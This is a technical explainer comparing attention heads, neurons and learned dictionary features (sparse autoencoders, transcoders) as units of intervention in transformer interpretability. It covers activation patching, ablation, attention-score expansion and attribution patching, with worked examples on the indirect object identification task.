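# Attention Heads or Learned Features: Choosing the Unit of Intervention in Transformer Interpretability

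## The parts of a transformer and the features learned from it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Engineers choose its architecture, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what those numbers do, often by changing something inside a trained transformer and observing the output. They can change a component, which is a part of the architecture, or a feature, which is a pattern that a second network has learned to detect in the transformer's activity.

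### From tokens to logits

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) turned sentences like this into a test they named indirect object identification (IOI). The example's wording comes from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues. The correct answer is whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. Even small models do well at the task, which helps explain why so many experiments use it. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

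The text first becomes a row of tokens, here fourteen, one for each word and one for the comma. Each token gets a vector, its embedding, which also carries information about its position. From then on every layer adds something to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. A layer consists of an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as two additions:

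$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore remove or replace one head's contribution without changing the other terms of the sum.

At the start, the stream over the final "to" contains nothing about Mary. Attention heads have to bring that information over, since they are the only components that move anything between positions. At position $i$, a head computes

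$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(x^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x\right)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ (the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one). The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_O$ and $W_V$ form the OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there. For the running prompt, a useful head at the final "to" would have a QK circuit that puts most of the weight on "Mary" and an OV circuit that writes "Mary" into the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable: one can freeze the attention weights and study the copying on its own. They also show that the heads of a layer work independently and simply add up, although programmers usually implement them as one large matrix multiplication.

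The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, and applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate. A second matrix, the down-projection, then returns the vector to the stream's size. A neuron is one coordinate of the longer vector, just before the down-projection. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, for any single coordinate of an activation vector anywhere in the model.

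After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at the final "to" into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A natural summary of the output for the running prompt is the logit difference, Logit(Mary) − Logit(John). Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the correct name had a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because other words also received some of the probability.

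Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. A component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change it. It is also nearly linear in the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They warn that the difference can grow because "John" has become less likely, with no gain for "Mary", and that an intervention that merely damages the model can have this effect.

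### Why researchers intervene

If a head at the final "to" puts most of its attention on "Mary", this suggests that the head affects the output, but the output may not depend on it at all. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear what earlier layers have written to the stream, so information can be present at one point and make no difference at the end. To learn whether the information matters, one has to change it. *PatchLens* (2026) likewise distinguishes techniques that read a model's internal state from activation patching, which intervenes on it.

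Activation patching takes three runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its internal values. A second run uses a corrupted or counterfactual prompt, say the same sentence with "Mary gave an apple to" at the end, for which the right answer is "John". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt, but with one internal value, such as the output of a single head, overwritten by the stored one. The result is the share of the lost logit difference (LD) that comes back:

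$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Repeating the third run for every head shows which heads carry the information.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting corrupted values into the clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the restoring kind denoising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose the model needs both of two heads to produce the right answer. Restoring one has no effect while the other remains corrupted, but corrupting either one spoils the answer, so only noising finds them. If either head is enough on its own, only denoising finds them. Denoising therefore tests whether a value is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising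 tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

Patching can only find parts that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Everything they share (that the text is English, that someone gives an apple to someone) stays fixed, and a component that handles only the shared matter will look idle. The choice of counterfactual prompt therefore settles what the experiment is about. Applied to the running prompt, whose names run "Mary and John … John", Heimersheim and Nanda's examples come out as follows:

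| Names in the counterfactual prompt | What differs | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now "John", the second name | Parts that carry the answer's identity or its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now "John", but still the first name | Parts that carry its identity only |
| Mary and John … Anna | No name occurs twice | Parts that depend on the repetition |
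| Anna and Paul … Carl | All the names are new | Any part involved in the task |

Some researchers have corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping those words for others, on questions such as where the Eiffel Tower is. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur on real text, and they recommend swapping words instead.

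Ablation is a blunter method, but it needs no second prompt. Zero ablation sets a value to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of texts. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because later layers may rely on a component's usual output as a constant. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the collection, so its effect depends on which texts are chosen. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is part of what the model needs.

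With these tools researchers look for a circuit: a small set of units, with the connections between them, that is responsible for a behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for IOI has 26 attention heads. To check such a claim, one ablates everything outside the circuit and asks how much of the behaviour is left. Marks and colleagues, and later Mueller and colleagues, define this faithfulness as

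$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure such as the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit ablated. If $m$ is 3.5 for $M$, 2.8 for $C$ and 0 for $\varnothing$, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some heads consistently make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out will outperform the full model. Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness as the difference between $m(M)$ and $m(C)$, so their figures are not directly comparable with this ratio.

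### Why components are not enough

A circuit of heads and blocks shows where a computation happens, but it may show much less about what is computed, because most components are polysemantic, meaning they take part in several unrelated behaviours. Elhage and colleagues give an example from a one-layer model. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because its QK and OV circuits cannot represent the three-way combination. Ablating that head would impair the model's prediction of both correct phrases.

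The usual explanation is superposition. A space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular, and these interfere little if only a few are in use at any moment. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by having features share dimensions. There is certainly pressure to do this, since halfway through a 50-layer transformer, by Elhage and colleagues' count, the residual stream has to carry information from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Li and Subramani (2026) argue in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that, as a result, if two tasks rely on different features in the same head or MLP block, their circuits will inevitably share that component.

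Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. The coordinate axes therefore have no special standing, and researchers have to find the meaningful directions another way.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions from examples. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the transformer and rebuilds it as a sum of a few entries from a long list, or dictionary:

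$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation (zero for most features on any given token), $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of the activation that the other terms don't reproduce. Training penalises both the size of the error and the total feature activation, and the second penalty keeps the number of active features small. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model, using 64 times as many features as activation dimensions. The error still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. People usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

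A transcoder has the same build but a different target. Its input is the input of an MLP block, and it learns to predict that block's output:

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features are inactive. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when a feature is active, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is what the feature adds to the output. An SAE rebuilds a vector that the transformer has already computed, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. A cross-layer transcoder, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes it, also learns the contributions to the outputs of all later MLP blocks.

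Dunefsky and colleagues explain why the difference matters. Suppose an SAE feature before an MLP block is active on Polish surnames, and patching shows that it drives a feature after the block on one sentence. This doesn't establish whether English surnames would drive the later feature too, because the path between the two features runs through many neurons whose responses change with the input. If transcoders replace the MLP blocks, the direct influence of one feature on a later one is the first feature's activation times a fixed number computed from the weights alone. Transcoder features were also about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE.

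### Components, features and neurons

Components such as attention heads are part of the model itself, so researchers can replace a head's output exactly without training anything first, but the head may serve several functions. A feature is usually narrower and easier to name. However, it belongs to a second model, called a dictionary, which researchers must train on up to billions of tokens and which reproduces the first model imperfectly. A finding about features may therefore partly reflect the dictionary rather than the original model.

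Neurons are a third option. Like heads, they are exact parts of the model and don't have to be learned separately. They are also far more numerous: the five models that Li and Subramani compared each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Researchers mostly ignored neurons as too polysemantic to be worth interpreting. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) argue in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that this was too hasty. They examined 13 openly available transcoders and found many features whose reading and writing directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, such features account for 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest, though they are much rarer in early layers. The remaining features vary more from one transcoder training run to the next,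 which makes it harder to argue that they are parts of the transformer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations but mix several meanings at weaker ones, which is the old complaint about neurons. Neurons also did badly on very specific patterns. For about three quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was active on the phrase itself in the text that activated the feature most strongly. The share for neurons was close to zero.

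## What each intervention changes, mathematically

Components pass information to each other by adding vectors to the residual stream, so intervening on a head or a feature is equivalent to adding one more vector. The choice of vector determines what a researcher can conclude from the result.

### Ablating a head

A head first averages the positions it attends to into a short vector $z_i$ with $d_{\text{head}}$ coordinates. The matrix $W_O$ then expands this vector to the width of the stream, $d_{\text{model}}$:

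$$h(x)_i = W_O z_i, \qquad z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

In GPT-2 small, $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64 and $d_{\text{model}}$ is 768. On any text, then, a head's output lies in the same subspace of at most 64 dimensions. An intervention on the head changes the stream at position $i$ by

$$\Delta x_i = r - h(x)_i$$

where $r$ is zero for zero ablation, the head's average output for mean ablation, and its output on another prompt for patching. With $r = 0$, everything the head wrote at that position disappears, whatever it was for. The choice of position matters too. A researcher who ablates a head only at the final "to" of the running prompt leaves it working at the other thirteen positions, and a head that does its job at the second "John" will look idle.

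### Editing a feature

An SAE writes the stream as $x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$. Suppose a researcher changes the activation of feature $i$ from $f_{\text{old}}$ to $f_{\text{new}}$ and keeps all the other terms. Subtracting the old sum from the new one leaves

$$\Delta x = (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})\, v_i$$

The edit changes the stream only along the feature's direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) sets $f_{\text{new}} = 0$, which subtracts the feature's activation times its direction. Patching takes $f_{\text{new}}$ from another prompt, and steering uses a value chosen by hand during generation.

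The bias and the error cancel only because both stay in place. If the model instead receives the SAE's edited reconstruction, it also loses $\varepsilon$, and the change becomes $(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})\,v_i - \varepsilon$. Losing $\varepsilon$ can have a large side effect. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream errors from their circuits in Pythia-70M severely disrupted the model, while removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Their method therefore treats each error as a unit that one can keep or ablate like a feature.

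Keeping the error also has a drawback. If the SAE captures only part of how the model represents "Mary", the rest stays in $\varepsilon$ or in other features, and the edit doesn't remove it. If ablating a feature has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

The size of an edit depends on the feature's activation as well as its direction, which complicates one of Liu and Deng's comparisons. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they removed features whose directions promote a coherent group of tokens, and the logit of the most strongly associated token moved by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing features without such a group moved the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13. The paired features had directions of nearly equal length and were active at the same position, but their activations were not matched. Each prompt was one on which the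 feature that promotes a coherent group reaches its peak activation, so some of the gap may reflect larger edits.

For a transcoder feature the algebra is the same, but the edit applies to the output of one MLP block:

$$\Delta\, \text{MLP}(x) = (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The rest of the block's output is unchanged, including the part that the transcoder fails to predict. A feature of a cross-layer transcoder has a separate direction for each layer it writes to, so one edit adds a different vector at each of those layers. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the MLP blocks. Results from the replacement model apply to the original only to the extent that the two compute in the same way.

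### Which part did it, and what did it represent?

Ablating a head identifies a part that mattered but not the content, since the deleted vector may have carried several kinds of information. With a feature in the residual stream the difficulty is reversed. Let $e_i$ be the direction that the SAE's encoder reads for feature $i$, and $\beta_i$ the encoder's bias. Since the stream is the embedding $x^{(0)}$ plus the outputs $c(x)$ of all earlier components,

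$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(e_i \cdot x^{(0)} + \sum_{c} e_i \cdot c(x) + \beta_i\Big)$$

Many components may have contributed to this sum, and setting $f_i$ to zero removes the activation they jointly produced without showing which ones contributed. Suppose four heads each contribute 1 and the bias is −2, so that the activation is 2. Ablating any one head halves the activation, and ablating any two brings it to zero, so the feature can't be attributed to a single head. A transcoder feature's effect is easier to localize because it comes from one known MLP block, although many components may have caused the feature to be active.

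Decomposing everything upstream of a feature can recover its contributors. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this in GPT-2 small, using dictionaries for each component that writes to the residual stream. The paper traces one feature that is active inside square brackets. In its test string, an earlier feature for the opening bracket supplies between 103% and 314% of the traced feature's activation, and negative contributions, chiefly from a closing-bracket feature, offset the excess. On average, 83.8% of the opening bracket's contribution passes through a single head in the next layer. The traced feature therefore has a main contributor, but finding it required the decomposition.

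Liu and Deng treat a feature as a pair of directions, an encoder direction that determines when the feature is active and a decoder direction that determines what it adds. Ablating the feature by setting its activation to zero tests only what it adds. A feature may respond to one thing and promote another, so a successful ablation doesn't confirm a label based on the texts where the feature is active.

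### Expanding an attention score

To understand a head one also has to know why it attended where it did. Before the softmax, the score that query position $q$ gives to key position $k$ is

$$s = \frac{x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$$

The score is bilinear: it is linear in each of the two stream vectors when the other stays fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, exploit this by writing both vectors as SAE features plus bias plus error and multiplying out. With $f_i$ for activations at the query and $g_j$ for activations at the key,

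$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s = \sum_{i,j} f_i g_j\, v_i^{T} W_{QK} v_j + \sum_i f_i\, v_i^{T} W_{QK} b + \sum_j g_j\, b^{T} W_{QK} v_j + b^{T} W_{QK} b + E$$

where $E$ collects the five products that involve an error at either position. The terms add up to the score exactly. In the first sum, the number $v_i^{T} W_{QK} v_j$ comes from the weights alone, and only the activations depend on the prompt. The third sum contains the head's standing preferences, which draw attention to certain key features whatever is active at the query. If $E$ is large, the dictionary has failed to explain the score.

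Real models complicate the formula in two ways. First, most normalise the stream before it enters a head, and the scaling depends on the whole vector. Kamath and colleagues linearise this step. Liu and Deng, who work from the weights without any prompt, normalise each feature separately as an approximation. Second, many models use rotary position embeddings, which make the interaction between two features depend on how far apart the tokens are. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs no dictionary. It uses a single forward pass to extract low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token.

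### A worked example

Take a head at the final "to" whose attention is divided between "Mary" and "John". Two features are active at the query, with activations 3 and 1, and two at "Mary", with activations 2 and 1. The first query feature interacts with the first key feature at +1, and the second with the second at −2. There are no cross terms, biases or errors, and the interactions already include the factor $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The score for "Mary" is

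$$s = (3 \times 2 \times 1) + (1 \times 1 \times -2) = 6 - 2 = 4$$

If "John" has a score of 0, the attention on "Mary" is $e^{4}/(e^{4}+1) \approx 0.98$. Removing the first query feature lowers the score for "Mary" to −2. If the score for "John" stays at 0, the attention on "Mary" falls to $e^{-2}/(e^{-2}+1) \approx 0.12$.

To compare this with ablating the head, suppose the OV circuit copies whichever name the head attends to, with full attention on "Mary" adding 1 to the logit difference and full attention on "John" subtracting 1.

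| Intervention | Score for "Mary" | Attention on "Mary" | Head's contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.98 | +0.96 |
| Zero-ablate the head's output | 4 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Remove the first query feature | −2 | 0.12 | −0.76 |
| Remove the second query feature | 6 | 0.998 | +0.995 |

Ablating the head leaves its attention unchanged but discards its output, which lowers the logit difference by 0.96. Removing the first query feature leaves the head running but makes it attend to the wrong name, which lowers the logit difference by 1.73. Editing one feature can therefore do more damage than deleting the whole head that reads it. Removing the second query feature (last row) changes the score by 2 but hardly changes the output, because the attention is already close to 1.

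The table covers only this one head. In a real model, removing a feature from the residual stream removes it for every later component that reads that position. To isolate a head's attention, Kamath and colleagues change a feature only in the input to the QK circuits of selected heads.

The expansion explains the score of one position, but the attention on that position also depends on the scores of the others. If "John" had also scored 4, the attention on "Mary" would have been 0.5, even though the four features and the sum would have been the same. A full explanation would therefore expand the other positions' scores too. Kamath and colleagues can compute these expansions, but they have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter.

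### Freezing attention

A head multiplies attention weights by copied vectors. Both depend on the residual stream, and the weights also pass through a softmax, so the head's output is nonlinear in the stream. If a researcher records the weights on a prompt and treats them as constants, the output is linear in the copied vectors. A feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$ at position $p_s$ then adds $a_s\, A_{p_t p_s} W_O W_V v_s$ to the stream at position $p_t$. This contribution is proportional to the feature's activation, and the contributions of different features add.

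If transcoders replace the MLP blocks and the normalisation scales are also held constant, every direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear. These influences are the edges of an attribution graph. Ge and colleagues prove that in their version of the graph, a feature's activation equals the sum of the contributions traced back to the graph's starting points, which are token embeddings, position embeddings and errors. They can therefore calculate how much of an output a circuit accounts for without ablating a head, which might cause other heads to compensate. This calculation describes the linear graph, so only an intervention can test whether the running model would respond in the same way.

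An edge between features at different positions passes through attention, but the graph doesn't show which heads were involved. Kamath and colleagues compute this as a head loading. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ one layer later, head $h$ carries

$$L_h = a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{T}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, v_s\right) A^{h}_{p_t p_s}$$

The attention part of the edge is $\sum_h L_h$, and head $h$'s share of that part is $L_h / \sum_{h'} L_{h'}$. The full edge also includes a part that runs through the MLP block and a part that the residual stream carries forward directly. Attention weights can be a poor guide to loadings. Suppose $a_s = 2$ and $a_t = 1$. One head has an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV term (the bracket in the formula) of 0.5, and another has 0.2 and 2. Their loadings are 0.9 and 0.8, so the second head contributes 47% of the attention part with less than a quarter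 of the first head's attention weight. If one head's loading is negative, another head's share may exceed 100%.

The formula requires features in adjacent layers. Between features further apart, information can pass through any head in each layer or skip the layer, so five layers with 12 heads each give $13^5 = 371{,}293$ possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer. However, they lose the linear treatment of the MLP blocks that transcoders provide, so an edge may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

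Frozen attention leaves out everything that a feature does by changing where a head attends. In the worked example, the query features affect the output only through the attention weights. A graph with frozen attention would give the first of them no influence through this head, although removing it reverses the head's contribution. Kamath and colleagues concede that this omission made their group's earlier graphs useless for many prompts. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output but did not show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. To fix this, they find the heads with high loadings on an edge and then expand those heads' attention scores.

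### Why a head can be polysemantic without superposition

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that superposition, the usual explanation of polysemantic units, is unavoidable for neurons but not for heads.

A neuron's output is its activation times one fixed vector. If a neuron is active on both surnames and chemical formulas, it adds the same vector in both cases, apart from its length. A later component that reads only this neuron can't distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires other neurons, and a meaning spread over several polysemantic neurons is superposition by definition. A head's output, in contrast, can vary over $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions. If a head writes along $u_1$ in one behaviour and along a perpendicular direction $u_2$ in another, a later component that reads along $u_1$ responds only to the first, without help from any other head.

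Luger and colleagues describe a possible example in Claude 3.5 Haiku of a head that is polysemantic without superposition. The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and this early head attends from the second part back to the first. It also links the pieces of long words and attends from one line break to the previous one. Its queries, keys and outputs each form separate clusters for the three behaviours. The example shows that the head is polysemantic but does not rule out superposition, because it is unknown whether other heads share in these behaviours.

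The equations limit this argument, because a head that attends to a single position $j$ outputs $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, and the query affects only the length of that vector. If the head attends to the same token for two behaviours, it therefore writes along the same direction for both, whatever the rank of the OV circuit. This explains the one-layer head's errors on "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", since it attends to "keep" in both cases. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the head attends to different tokens for the three behaviours, so it can separate them.

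High rank also causes problems for features. A head that copies names writes a different vector for each name, so removing the "Mary" feature from its output stops it from copying that name but no others. Existing dictionaries for attention layers give each feature a single output direction. Luger and colleagues observe that these dictionaries therefore split copying into many features, although it may be better treated as one behaviour. In such a case, the whole head would be a better unit for describing the mechanism than the features.

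### Estimating many effects at once

Measuring the effect of each unit by intervention takes one forward pass per unit. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron values to test, by the count of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Researchers therefore often begin with attribution patching, which estimates the effects from the gradient of the output measure $m$. If $a$ is the current value of a unit and $a'$ the value that an intervention would give it,

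$$m(a') - m(a) \;\approx\; \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$$

The unit can be anything with a numerical value. For a head, $a$ is its output vector. For an SAE feature, $a$ is the activation $f_i$, and the estimate becomes $(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})\, v_i \cdot \nabla_x m$, the dot product of the edit from earlier in this section and the gradient at the residual stream. For zero ablation, $a' = 0$. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all units on a pair of prompts.

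The formula assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate, which is badly wrong where a softmax is saturated. In the worked example, the attention on "Mary" is 0.982, and its slope with respect to the score is $0.982 \times 0.018 \approx 0.018$. Removing the first query feature lowers the score by 6, so the estimated fall in attention is 0.11. The actual fall is 0.86, eight times as large. Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B. They correct these errors by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

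A second kind of false negative arises when a unit's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. Suppose the two effects are +1.00 and −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the second is too large by a tenth, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01 and the unit looks irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which requires a backward pass per layer. False negatives matter more than false positives because researchers usually check the highest-scoring units with real patching but may never check a unit with a mistakenly low score.

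Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error in general. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $m$, it is

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H\, \delta + \text{a remainder of third order in } \delta$$

The first term measures how the slope changes along the way and takes one extra backward pass to compute. Most of this curvature comes from the network after the unit. In three model families, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. The two were also almost uncorrelated, so correcting for the neuron's own nonlinearity made the estimates worse.

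Zhang and Wang compared attribution estimates with real patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five units with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the difference between the largest and smallest effects. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average error was 18%. One head there ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution, and adding the second-order term moved that head to 12th.

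The correction can overshoot when $\delta$ is large. On IOI in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Dividing the change into five smaller steps and correcting each brought the error down to 18%, and the same procedure reduced it to 3% in GPT-2 small. But on factual questions in Pythia-410M, the error only fell from 69% to 64%. The estimate should approach the true effect as the steps get smaller, so either five steps were far too few or most of that error has another source. Marks and colleagues found the plain formula accurate for most SAE features and errors in Pythia-70M, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. They used integrated gradients, which average the slope over several points between the original and changed activations.

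Even exact effects of changing single units don't add up to the effect of changing several together, for instance when either of two heads is enough for the right answer. In the second-order expansion, these interactions appear as terms $\delta_i^{T} H_{ij}\, \delta_j$ for pairs of units. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because the number of passes needed to compute them all grows with the square of the number of units.

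## What must exist before each intervention can be made

To patch an attention head, a researcher needs a model with public weights and code that can read and change its internal activations. Patching a feature also requires a dictionary trained on that model's activations at the point where the researcher wants to intervene. Many open models have no published dictionary, and training one takes a lot of compute.

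### The requirements

Both kinds of experiment require the model's weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on it at either level. Researchers who have a model's weights attach hooks, small functions that run when the computation reaches a chosen point and can read or overwrite the value there. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) builds on two libraries that supply hooks. TransformerLens supports the common model families. NNSight works with every language model on Hugging Face, the main public repository, but runs more slowly in circuit-tracer.

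Patching usually requires counterfactual prompts too, and they have to be constructed differently for each task. Li and Subramani paired each addition problem with a different one, changed one element of a logical expression to flip its truth value, and reordered the options of multiple-choice questions to change the correct letter. Ablation doesn't need such pairs, and neither does UNPACK, a method that Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) present in *Every Component is a Lookup*. Using a single forward pass, UNPACK divides credit for the answer's logit among the components that contributed to it, then repeats the division backwards through the layers until it reaches the input tokens. On 97 of 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the indirect object received more credit than any other token. Because UNPACK doesn't intervene on the model, Chen and colleagues checked its component scores by knocking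 components out. They applied it to five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, without training anything, whereas a feature study would have needed a set of dictionaries for each model.

| Requirement | Heads and MLP blocks | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights and hooks | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual prompts | For patching, not for ablation | For patching, not for ablation |
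| Trained dictionary | No | One for each site |
| Labels | No, but the researcher must work out each part's role | Example texts for every feature, and usually a written label |
| Memory | The model | The model and its dictionaries |
| Check of fit | No | Error and sparsity on this checkpoint and these prompts |

Learned substitutes for attention heads, such as Lorsa, have the same requirements as other dictionaries.

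A new dictionary contains numbered features without names. To use the dictionary in circuit-tracer, its owner must run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate each feature most, and upload them. A language model then usually writes a label from these passages. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) tests the label by giving it to a model with a shuffled list of passages and asking which ones activate the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains how such a test can miss an incomplete label. Suppose a feature is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so the test won't show that a label mentioning only Socrates is incomplete. High scores may also reveal little about the model if networks with random weights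 score about as well, as the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) indicates.

Dictionaries can take up more memory than the model. Gemma-2-2B has 2.6 billion parameters and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. An SAE with 16,384 features needs an encoder and a decoder of 2,304 × 16,384 numbers each, so SAEs for all 26 layers have 2.0 billion parameters in total. With 65,536 features per layer, the total is 7.9 billion. Cross-layer transcoders are far larger because each feature has a separate direction for every layer it writes to. Hanna and colleagues trained one with 2.5 million features for this model. If the features are spread evenly over the layers, it has over 80 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the model. Their tool keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed.

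To check that an SAE fits, the researcher first confirms that the hook reads activations from the same location as in training. The attention SAEs in Google's first suite for Gemma 2 read the combined outputs of all heads before $W_O$, while its MLP SAEs read the block's output after a normalisation step. A hook on the wrong side of either operation gives the SAE vectors of a kind it was not trained on. The researcher then measures how many features are active per token, how much of the variance the SAE fails to explain, and how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. All three can differ between the training text and the experiment's prompts.

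### Counting the units in Gemma-2-2B

Each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers has eight attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 234 components. Each MLP block has 9,216 neurons, for a total of 239,616. Li and Subramani used one residual-stream SAE per layer, each with 16,384 features, for a total of 425,984. The model's architecture fixes the first two totals, but the third depends on which SAEs one downloads. With the wider SAEs, it would have been 1,703,936.

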